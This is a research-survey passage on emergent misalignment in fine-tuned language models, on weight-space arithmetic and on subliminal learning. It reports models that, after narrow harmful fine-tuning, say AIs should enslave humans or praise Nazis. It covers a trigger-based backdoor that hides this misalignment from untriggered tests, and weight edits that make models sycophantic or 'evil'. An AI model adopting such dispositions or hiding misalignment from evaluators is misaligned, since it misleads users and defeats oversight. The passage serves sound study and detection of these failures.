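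## Emergent misalignment: small updates that change behaviour broadly

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes moves a model in the harmful directions that worst-case bounds allow for, which makes those bounds more important. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. It is an important case for weight distance because the training seems to change what a model favours in many situations, not just how it does one task.

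### The original finding

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for simple Python and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it thought about humans and AI. Some of its answers were normal, but in others it said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for Nazis.

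A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues chose the eight because they gave interesting results, so 6% is probably the fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

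Three comparison models helped to identify the cause, as Evans, a co-author, explained in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*:

- A model trained on secure answers to the same kind of request showed no misalignment.
- A model trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a security course, showed almost none.
- A jailbroken model, trained to accept harmful requests, behaved quite differently. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

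The comparison with requested code suggests that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself. The number of unique examples also matters. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, models trained on 500 unique examples showed little misalignment.

Betley and colleagues could also hide the effect. When they trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a trigger, it gave misaligned answers to other questions only if the trigger was present. A test without the trigger would have missed the misalignment, although the model's weights are the same either way.

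### How few numbers the change needs

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't measure how far the fine-tuning moved them. They can in open models, where very small adapters are enough to produce emergent misalignment. Following earlier work by Edward Turner and colleagues, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a single rank-one LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has about 14 billion weights, 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

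At rank one, the LoRA factor $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, the adapter therefore has

$$5{,}120 + 5{,}120 = 10{,}240$$

trainable numbers, or one for every 1.4 million weights in the model. (An adapter for one of the larger feed-forward matrices needs nearly twice as many.) The update $BA$ can still change all 26 million entries of the 5,120 × 5,120 matrix. It leaves the other 99.8% of the model's weights exactly as they were.

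A low rank doesn't limit an update's length, and Rao and colleagues multiplied $BA$ by 256 before adding it to the weights. But an adapter on one matrix can move the whole model only so far unless it overwhelms that matrix. Suppose the matrix has entries of typical size for the model. Changing it by its full length would then move the model by

$$\sqrt{\frac{26.2 \text{ million}}{14 \text{ billion}}} \approx 4.3\%$$

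of the model's length. Changing the matrix by a tenth of its length would move the model by 0.43%.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, offer an explanation for why a small update can change behaviour broadly. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference, which gave a direction of 5,120 numbers. Adding this direction to the residual stream made a normal model give misaligned answers, and removing it from misaligned models made them behave better. A general representation of bad behaviour therefore seems to exist before the harmful fine-tuning, and a small update only has to activate it.

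Nadaf found something similar with four directions per layer, taken from the same Qwen model before any harmful training. Removing them from the model's internal signals throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the four directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

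The same directions are much harder to find in the weights. When Nadaf prevented the weights from being updated along them, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7% without the restriction. Only 0.3% of a finished update lay along these directions, and subtracting that part didn't help. So a direction that controls behaviour when added to a model's internal signals may not help identify which part of the weight change to undo.

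### A narrow solution and a general one

Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise stay the same, so that they could compare it with one that had become misaligned in general.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the generally misaligned version, which gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With twelve good examples for each bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

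Soligo and colleagues therefore penalised changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects:

$$\text{training loss} = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the harmful medical answers. The second is a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on matching questions about other subjects, such as finance. Its weight, $\lambda$, went as high as a million. The resulting narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

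They made such pairs in three ways: with a rank-one adapter, a rank-32 adapter, and a steering vector, which is a learned list of numbers added to the residual stream. All three acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

| Comparison | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Bad answers to medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
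| Length at which the update fits the medical data best | typically shorter | typically longer |
| Loss on the medical data at that length | lower | higher |
| Rise in loss when noise is added | smaller | larger |
| KL divergence from the original model | about double | about half |

The scaling test multiplied each finished update $\Delta\theta$ by a factor $s$ and measured the loss of the model with weights $\theta_0 + s\,\Delta\theta$ on the bad medical advice. This compares the two solutions over a range of lengths, so the result doesn't depend on when training stopped. The general solution had the lower loss even when each update was scaled to its own best length.

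The noise test replaced the trained numbers $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is noise perpendicular to $x$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the result is $0.8x + 0.6y$. If $y$ is as long as $x$, the length stays the same and only the direction changes. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three set-ups.

The narrow solution also depended on the penalty. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training, both the steering vector and the adapters returned to general misalignment. Training a generally misaligned model with the penalty eventually made its misalignment narrow.

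The KL result is the most important one for weight distance. The general solution fits the data with a shorter weight update, but its outputs diverge about twice as far from the original model's. Ranking the two models by weight distance from the original would therefore put the one that gives bad advice only on medicine farther away than the one that gives misaligned answers to all kinds of questions.

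The penalty directly limited how much the narrow model could change on other subjects, which explains part of the KL gap. But the general solution also had about double the KL divergence on medical questions, where both models had learned to give bad advice, and it changed predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than a narrow update of the same length did. The general direction therefore seems unusually effective at changing outputs.

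Scaling up a fine-tuning update can expose misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Some models fine-tuned with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so their misalignment looked narrow. Scaling up the same update, without further training, made these models generally misaligned. The original update had already moved the weights in the harmful direction, but not far enough to show in the answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling no longer had this effect. Testing a few scaled-up versions of an update could therefore be a useful check on a model that seems safe, though it would reveal only problems that lie farther in the same direction.

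It is less clear why the general solution fits better. One proposed explanation is that a narrow model must distinguish medical questions from others, and its rare mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose a general model gives every bad medical answer in the training data a probability of 0.5. Its average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is 0.69. A narrow model might give a probability of 0.6 in 95% of cases but only 0.01 in the other 5%, where it misclassifies the question as non-medical. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss, at 0.72.

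One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical without going on to praise dictators. Nobody has yet measured whether such mistakes account for the difference. Soligo and colleagues say that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a new model will generalise. According to the 2026 conference version of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts surveyed in advance failed to foresee emergent misalignment, so predicting generalisation by judgement is evidently hard.

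### LoRA against full fine-tuning

If a short update can change behaviour more than a long one, limiting the length of updates may do little to control emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in part by training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the original 6,000 insecure-code examples, using either a version of rank-32 LoRA applied throughout the model or full fine-tuning. They evaluated each resulting model on the eight original questions.

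| Training data | Misaligned answers after LoRA | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.0% |

Models trained on insecure code with LoRA gave ten times as many misaligned answers as models trained on it with full fine-tuning. The main comparison used different learning rates and hardware for the two methods, but the gap remained when Drake and Eberstadt matched both. The two methods gave similar results when the training data was bad medical advice. The code figures combine four training runs per method, and the medical figures come from one run per method.

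One proposed explanation for the difference is how much freedom each method has. Full fine-tuning can build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. A low-rank adapter has less capacity to do this, so it may instead activate a general misaligned persona that already exists in the model and helps with the task. Bad medical advice may be so close to that persona that training activates it under either method. This is plausible, but a direct measure of closeness separated the datasets only weakly.

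Results at different LoRA ranks fit the explanation, at least at first sight.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

A rank-64 adapter has 64 times as many trainable numbers as a rank-one adapter, but it caused about an eighth as much misalignment. The rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss, so Drake and Eberstadt treat the result as a combined effect of rank and the amount of learning. The result comes from one training run per rank. In the same series, the models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such pattern, and their misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

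The direct test of weight distance added a penalty on it to full fine-tuning:

$$\text{training loss} = L_{\text{code}} + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The second term is the squared distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the update shorter.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% |

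Misalignment stayed near zero at every penalty strength, but the penalty affected the model in other ways. The share of insecure code in its answers fell from 9.9% to zero, and the share of coherent answers rose from 59% to 99%. The small rise in misalignment, from one answer in 800 to nine in 800, may partly reflect the greater number of coherent answers, since incoherent ones can't count as misaligned.

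This rules out the explanation that full fine-tuning avoided broad misalignment because its updates were too long. It doesn't show that a distance penalty would fail to prevent misalignment, because there was almost none to prevent. Testing that would require adding the penalty to training that does misalign the model, such as full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The penalty was also tested in only one run, on insecure code.

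Distance was also a poor guide when Drake and Eberstadt looked at the model's internal signals. Full fine-tuning on insecure code moved these signals about 1.75 times as far as rank-one LoRA did, but slightly away from the misaligned direction instead of towards it. On another set of texts, the LoRA models' signals also moved slightly away from that direction, though less than those of the fully fine-tuned model.

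All of these results come from one model family, Qwen2.5. The main LoRA result, misalignment in the instruction-tuned model, appeared in only four of five runs, while full fine-tuning produced almost no misalignment in any of them. The contrast is strong evidence that models can learn from the same examples by different methods and end up with different dispositions, but weak evidence that full fine-tuning would be safe for any other model.

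### How broad and robust the effect is

The largest replication suggests that emergent misalignment from insecure code is far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models by having them complete 240 unfinished sentences. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs than a copy trained on secure code. Both have more than 200 billion weights.

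Insecure code may be a weak way to cause emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and all of them became misaligned, including models with as few as half a billion weights. The size threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found is therefore probably specific to the data and the test. It still matters for weight distance, because the same training can have broad effects in one model and hardly any in another.

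The misalignment also varies across questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could predict this variation using the model from before the harmful fine-tuning. They measured how far the model's internal signals for each question lay from the average for the training questions. Questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Unlike weight distance, this distance between questions inside one model gives some indication of where the behaviour will change.

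Misalignment also depends on the format of the training data. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. The misaligned direction also doesn't always carry over from one dataset to another. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. Soligo and colleagues had reported similarities above 0.8 between fine-tuned models, but given these results, their single direction may describe a family of similar cases better than it describes emergent misalignment as a whole.

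In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A model trained to give bad medical advice was therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary.

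Some apparent misalignment may come from the scoring. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual judge counts answers as misaligned when the model has only carried over the content or style of its training data. A model trained on financial advice might bring up risky investments when answering a general question, and a model trained on fiction might answer a safety question with a story. Excluding such cases lowered several of the measured rates. Jan Betley replied in the comments that an overcount matters less if one only wants to know whether the effect exists, but that it is crucial when comparing how strongly different models show it. Relating weight distance to misalignment requires such comparisons, so it needs the stricter scoring.

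Researchers also disagree about what the model has learned. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning breaks the controls that developers added after pretraining, so the model reverts to its earlier behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein's results give this some support, because models that started out better aligned tended to worsen more. But the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, and base models, which never had those controls, show the effect too. When Betley and colleagues tested a base model with a prompt format that presented it as an assistant, 58% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after training on secure code.

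Drake and Eberstadt's measurements also count against the explanation that the model simply lost its controls. Training on secure or insecure code moved the instruction-tuned model's internal signals back towards the base model by similar amounts, but broad misalignment appeared only after training on insecure code with LoRA. A return towards the base model therefore cannot fully explain the misalignment.

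Fine-tuning on aligned data seems to correct emergent misalignment, but how quickly and how lastingly depends on details of the data. Askin and colleagues found that aligned data from almost any combination of subject and task removed most of the misalignment. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned during another round of harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, harmful training could misalign the model again.

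### Whether behaviour jumps during training

A sudden change in values would be the worst case for anyone who relies on small updates. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in the training of a rank-one adapter, in which the path of its weights turned abruptly. Rao and colleagues repeated the measurement. At each step $t$ they compared the adapter's weights $v$ five steps earlier and five steps later:

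$$\cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

The result is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200, but the model's answers didn't change at the same time. In later rounds of harmful and corrective training, the measure rose and fell repeatedly with no consistent relation to misalignment. Soligo and colleagues saw the transition with LoRA adapters but not with steering vectors, and suspect it arises from training several components together. If so, the transition is a feature of the adapter and doesn't show that the model's values suddenly changed.

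Measured behaviour mostly changes gradually. Evans reported that the probabilities of insecure code and of misaligned answers both rose steadily during training, and that the models trained on insecure and secure code began to differ very early. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually rose smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules to reduce misalignment at the same training loss, but found no meaningful improvement.

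Schreiber and Goldstein saw a later and sharper change. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model showed almost no misalignment up to step 8 of 40, by which time it had learned 93% of the coding task. Misalignment then rose steeply. Across the seven runs that led to misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect had learned an average of 93% of the task. Two checkpoints can therefore be almost equally good at the task but otherwise behave very differently. Stopping training early might avoid the misalignment, although an effect too small to be significant can still be present.

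The measurement method probably explains much of this disagreement. If every answer's alignment score falls steadily from 40 to 20 over 20 training steps, and answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, the share of misaligned answers jumps from zero to 100% halfway through, even though the model changed gradually.

Nadaf measured probabilities instead and found a change at the first training step. The optimizer's first step moves every trainable weight up or down by the same amount, so first steps on different datasets have the same length and differ only in direction. The first step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, by about 7% more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But a first step on harmless chat also raised it, and after 375 steps the insecure-code models' answers were judged no more misaligned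 than those of the educational-code models. The effect of the first step's direction therefore didn't reliably predict how the finished models would differ.

Since output probabilities change continuously with the weights, the rate of misaligned answers to a fixed set of questions can't literally jump if the answers are drawn at random. Emergent misalignment is therefore a steep slope, and the bound $V \le K \cdot D$ can survive it if $K$ is large enough. Suppose a rank-one update moves a model by 0.43% of its length, as in the calculation above, and raises the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40%. Then $K$ must be at least

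$$\frac{40}{0.0043} \approx 9{,}300$$

With that $K$, the bound allowed any amount of misalignment once an update exceeded about 1.1% of the model's length. To guarantee a change of at most one percentage point, a developer would have to keep the update below 0.011% of that length. The shortest stage of post-training that Altaf measured in OLMo 2 was nearly 30 times as long as that.

The requirement that greater distance mean greater difference fails more directly. Soligo and colleagues trained two models from the same starting weights on the same bad advice. The general update changed the model's outputs about twice as much as the narrow one, yet fitted the data with a smaller change to the weights.

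## Models that share a starting point: what weight differences reveal and transmit

Soligo and colleagues' narrow and general models started from the same weights, yet the lengths of their updates still ranked them in the wrong order. But a shared starting point also lets us use the direction of an update. If two models are trained from the same checkpoint, each unit in one corresponds to the unit in the same position in the other, so subtracting their weights compares matching units. We can then compare updates, add them or average the models, and usually get meaningful results.

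### Why updates can be added

Suppose one round of fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta_0$ by $u$ and another round, also starting from $\theta_0$, changes them by $v$. If both updates are small, their effects on the outputs $f$ add up:

$$f(\theta_0 + u + v) \approx f(\theta_0) + Ju + Jv$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each weight. For example, a network that computes $w_1w_2$ outputs 1 when both weights are 1. Raising either weight alone by 0.1 gives 1.1, and raising both gives 1.21, close to the 1.2 that the formula predicts. Raising either weight alone by 1 gives 2, but raising both gives 4, while the formula predicts 3.

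Distance is also more informative among such models. *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models* (Gueta, Venezian and colleagues, 2023) found that models fine-tuned on the same dataset form a tight cluster, while models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task form a looser one. Points between the models performed at least as well as the models themselves, even on tasks that none of them had trained on. The centre of such a cluster was at least as good a starting point for further fine-tuning as the pretrained model on 11 of 12 datasets.

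This is the best evidence that nearby models are alike, but the similarity it shows is in training data and performance. Juneja and colleagues' 100 BERT models all trained on the same dataset, yet they split into two groups that handled unusual sentences differently. Models in a tight cluster can therefore have different dispositions.

### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the term "task vector" for a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the pretrained model it started from. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained model produced one model that performed well on all the tasks. Subtracting a task vector could remove a behaviour, such as writing toxic text, while preserving performance on other tasks.

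A task vector contains everything that the fine-tuning changed, including the format and length of the answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* isolates one trait by using two fine-tunes with opposite aims. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the method works as follows:

1. A model answers simple questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that asks for sycophancy. It then answers under a prompt that asks for the opposite.
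2. One copy of the model trains on the sycophantic answers and another on the opposite ones, both without the system prompts. Their weights become $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives the direction $w = \theta_+ - \theta_-$.
4. Adding a multiple of $w$ to a model's weights makes it more sycophantic, and subtracting one makes it less so. The model can be the original or one fine-tuned from it.

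Let $c$ be the change that both runs share and $s$ the change due to the trait. If the two runs reach $\theta_0 + c + s$ and $\theta_0 + c - s$, subtracting the second from the first cancels $c$ and leaves $2s$. In practice the two runs won't learn the common part in exactly the same way, so some of it remains.

On questions unlike those used in training, this method often controlled behaviour better than activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal signals while it runs. In particular, it was better at changing the content of sycophantic answers, not just their tone. It could also remove some of the sycophancy a model had picked up during fine-tuning for another task, while keeping the model's gains on that task.

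In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on two open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used a language model to score each trait from 0 to 100, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to check for side effects.

| Model and trait | Trait before | Trait after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
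| Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 3.6 | 87.1 | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sycophancy | 4.4 | 91.0 | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1, "evil" | 0.0 | 90.7 | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, "evil" | 0.0 | 65.6 | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1, hallucination | 17.0 | 99.1 | 77.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, hallucination | 11.5 | 100.0 | 78.5% | 63.8% |

The direction of a weight difference can carry a trait. The side effects vary a great deal, though, partly because Perin and colleagues chose the edit strength that gave the highest trait score while the answers stayed coherent. Side effects also varied when they subtracted a direction. In a set-up where the unedited Llama model scored above 90 on all three traits, subtracting the hallucination direction lowered the hallucination score to 3.3, but accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell to 0.3%. Subtracting the sycophancy direction lowered the sycophancy score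 from 92.1 to 24.9 with no loss in mathematics.

Perin and colleagues also built weight-space directions without fine-tuning. They took a steering direction from the model's activations and converted it into a rank-one change to each of the chosen weight matrices. Before scaling, each change has the same norm as the matrix it modifies, so a single multiplier sets how far every edited matrix moves relative to its own norm. Edits for two different traits that use the same multiplier therefore have equal norms but quite different effects.

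### Recognising a misaligned update by its direction

The same arithmetic can help detect a trait. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* builds an "evil" direction from opposite fine-tunes and computes its cosine with the weight updates from other training runs. With a few exceptions, updates that caused emergent misalignment had higher cosines than updates from control datasets. This method doesn't require seeing the model misbehave, so it might detect a disposition that behavioural tests miss. The evidence is preliminary, and the direction comes from misbehaviour that researchers already knew how to produce, so the method could miss a different kind of misalignment if it changes the weights in another direction.

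The choice of reference direction matters a lot. Nadaf used the direction that, in the model before harmful training, most steeply raises the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. This test failed to separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning. Three updates that had made models broadly misaligned had cosines of only about 0.003 to 0.004 with that direction, lower than the cosine for the first training step on harmless chat. One likely reason is that the steepest direction at the start describes only the first small step, and a long training run usually goes in a different direction overall. The difference between two finished fine-tunes includes the changes made over the whole run.

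### Mixing models trained on different rewards

If updates add up, averaging two models should give a compromise between what they favour. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, provided early evidence for this. They fine-tuned copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each on a different reward, and then mixed the weights:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

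Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gives a range of compromises from two training runs. The usual alternative is to train a new model for each weighting of the rewards.

The method relies on a version of linear mode connectivity for rewards: each reward $R_k$ at a mixed point should be at least as high as the straight line between its values at the two ends,

$$R_k(\theta_\lambda) \ge (1-\lambda)\,R_k(\theta_1) + \lambda\,R_k(\theta_2)$$

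For instance, if one model scores 10 for completeness and 2 for accuracy, and the other scores 4 and 8, the average of the two models should score at least 7 for completeness and 5 for accuracy.

In one experiment, LLaMA-7b, an early open language model from Meta, was trained to summarise news using two rewards, one favouring complete summaries and the other factual ones. The mixed models satisfied the condition and came close to models trained directly on weighted rewards. Rame and colleagues measured how far each set of models fell short of an ideal point. On news, the mixed models scored 0.367 and the directly trained ones 0.340. On Reddit posts, the mixed models were slightly closer to the ideal, at 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging four models, each trained on a different reward for helpfulness, also worked.

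The accompanying proof assumes that each reward is a quadratic function of the weights and that all the rewards curve along the same axes. These assumptions are reasonable when the models stay close together, which pretraining encourages. The condition also sets only a minimum reward along the line. This rules out a sudden loss but not a sudden gain, so it doesn't bound how quickly a disposition can change.

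Developers have since used the method on a company's assistant with 32 billion weights, as *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes. They trained one expert per reward and merged the weights. Training on all the rewards at once had required a delicate balance, which they would have had to find again whenever they added an ability. The order of merging still mattered, and merging the two experts with automatically checkable rewards first gave the best result.

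Merging doesn't always work. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the experts differ too much, the merged model may do badly on every objective. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to predict which images people prefer, then mixed its weights with those of its base model to try to recover lost visual reasoning. Preference accuracy changed along the line between the two models as linear mode connectivity predicts, but visual reasoning did not, and no mixture improved on the original models. A smooth trade-off in the trained reward therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth change in anything else, including values that nobody has turned into a reward.

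### What weights record about ancestry and training

The cosine between two models' weights is a good test of ancestry. Related releases usually have cosines of 0.99 or more, so the cosine of 0.00 between the OLMo 2 assistant and its supposed base revealed a mismatch. To find the assistant's real ancestor, Altaf compared it with checkpoints from three intermediate training runs. Two had cosines of 0.991 with the assistant, and the third had 0.995. All three are clearly related to it, so identifying the most likely parent depended on a difference of 0.004.

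Long further training can lower the cosine similarity between a model and its real base, as it did for the code and mathematics models. A low cosine is therefore weaker evidence of separate ancestry than a high one is of shared ancestry.

The shape of the difference is much less informative. Altaf measured shape by stable rank, which is a matrix's squared length divided by the part of that squared length in its strongest direction. It is low if a few directions dominate. As a share of the maximum, stable rank was 0.080 for the OLMo 2 fine-tuning update and 0.077 for the difference between the unrelated pair, against 0.336 for random noise. From the shape alone, someone could easily mistake the difference between two unrelated models for a fine-tuning update.

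Weights also reflect something about what a model learned in training. Altaf trained a small Qwen model on preference data, once with the real labels and once, as a control, with half of them swapped. Both runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Altaf reports that the two weight updates had the same length, 1.37, and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055, but different directions. Altaf also repeated the run with real labels, using another seed and sample of data. The last column gives the distance between the finished models, assuming that this third update also had length 1.37.

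| Pair of updates | Cosine | Approximate distance between the models |
|---|---|---|
| First and second real runs | 0.084 | 1.85 |
| First real run and control | 0.040 | 1.90 |
| Second real run and control | 0.001 | 1.94 |

The two real runs had a higher cosine with each other than either had with the control, even though they shared only 16% of their training pairs, while the first run and the control shared all of them. Altaf doesn't treat the cosine as a pure measure of preference, because shared data also affects it and there was only one control run. The first real run and the control had a cosine of 0.040 even though the control had learned no consistent preference, which supports this caution.

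A cosine of 0.084 is small, but it is far larger than expected between random directions with hundreds of millions of entries. Euclidean distance barely reflects this similarity. Two models that had learned the same kind of preference were nearly as far apart as a model that had learned it and a model that had learned no preference.

The sign of an update matters too. When Altaf compared the 16 strongest directions of each update without regard to sign, the first real run overlapped almost as much with the control (0.27) as with the second real run (0.28). Swapping a label reverses what the pair teaches, and an update and its exact opposite have the same strongest directions. The unsigned comparison was better at identifying the kind of training data. In the small Qwen model, runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32, and runs on different kinds by 0.20 to 0.22.

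### Whether safety has directions of its own

A direction that changes one trait might also affect many other things. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own separate set of directions, which developers could then protect during later fine-tuning. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they compared the base model's weights with those of its aligned version to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They did the same for versions they had trained only on safe answers.

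They then fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along the candidate safety directions. This part made up the same share of the update's squared length for both kinds of training. Keeping these directions tended to make the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping random ones did, though the difference was sometimes slight. When three-quarters of the directions were kept, the smallest Llama model scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.55 for random directions.

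Removing the directions didn't help either. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, removing the candidate directions from the update reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but reduced mathematical ability faster. In a third experiment, the updates from safety training and harmful training never overlapped more than the other pairs of updates, and sometimes overlapped least. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that defences based on such subspaces have fundamental limits.

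This is compatible with the success of weight steering. Adding a direction can make a model more sycophantic even if the same direction also affects its mathematics, as it did in Qwen. The methods also differ, since steering uses one signed direction built from opposite examples, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a subspace that matters for safety and little else. But their results are evidence against using the share of an update that lies in a "safety subspace" to measure how much the update changes a model's values.

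### Subliminal learning

When two models share starting weights, traits can also pass from one to the other through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a language model, the teacher, received a system prompt saying that it loved owls and then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, but mostly disappeared when the teacher and student started from different weights.

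The effect also occurs without language, in a small image classifier. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a network that had ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same random weights and learned to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of pure noise. Although it never trained on digits or labels, it classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

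### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared weights matter. The derivation here follows the one in Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let the teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and let training move the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. The student then learns to copy some of the teacher's outputs $h$ by minimising

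$$\tfrac12\,\|h(\theta) - h(\theta_0 + \Delta_T)\|^2$$

The teacher's outputs have changed by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the copied outputs at $\theta_0$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore moves the student by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

Taking the dot product with the teacher's update gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

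The squared distance from the student to the teacher is now

$$\|\Delta_T - \Delta_S\|^2 = \|\Delta_T\|^2 - 2\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 + \|\Delta_S\|^2$$

The last term is proportional to $\eta^2$, so it is negligible for a small enough learning rate. To first order, the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. It moves closer unless $J\Delta_T = 0$, which means the teacher's training left the copied outputs unchanged.

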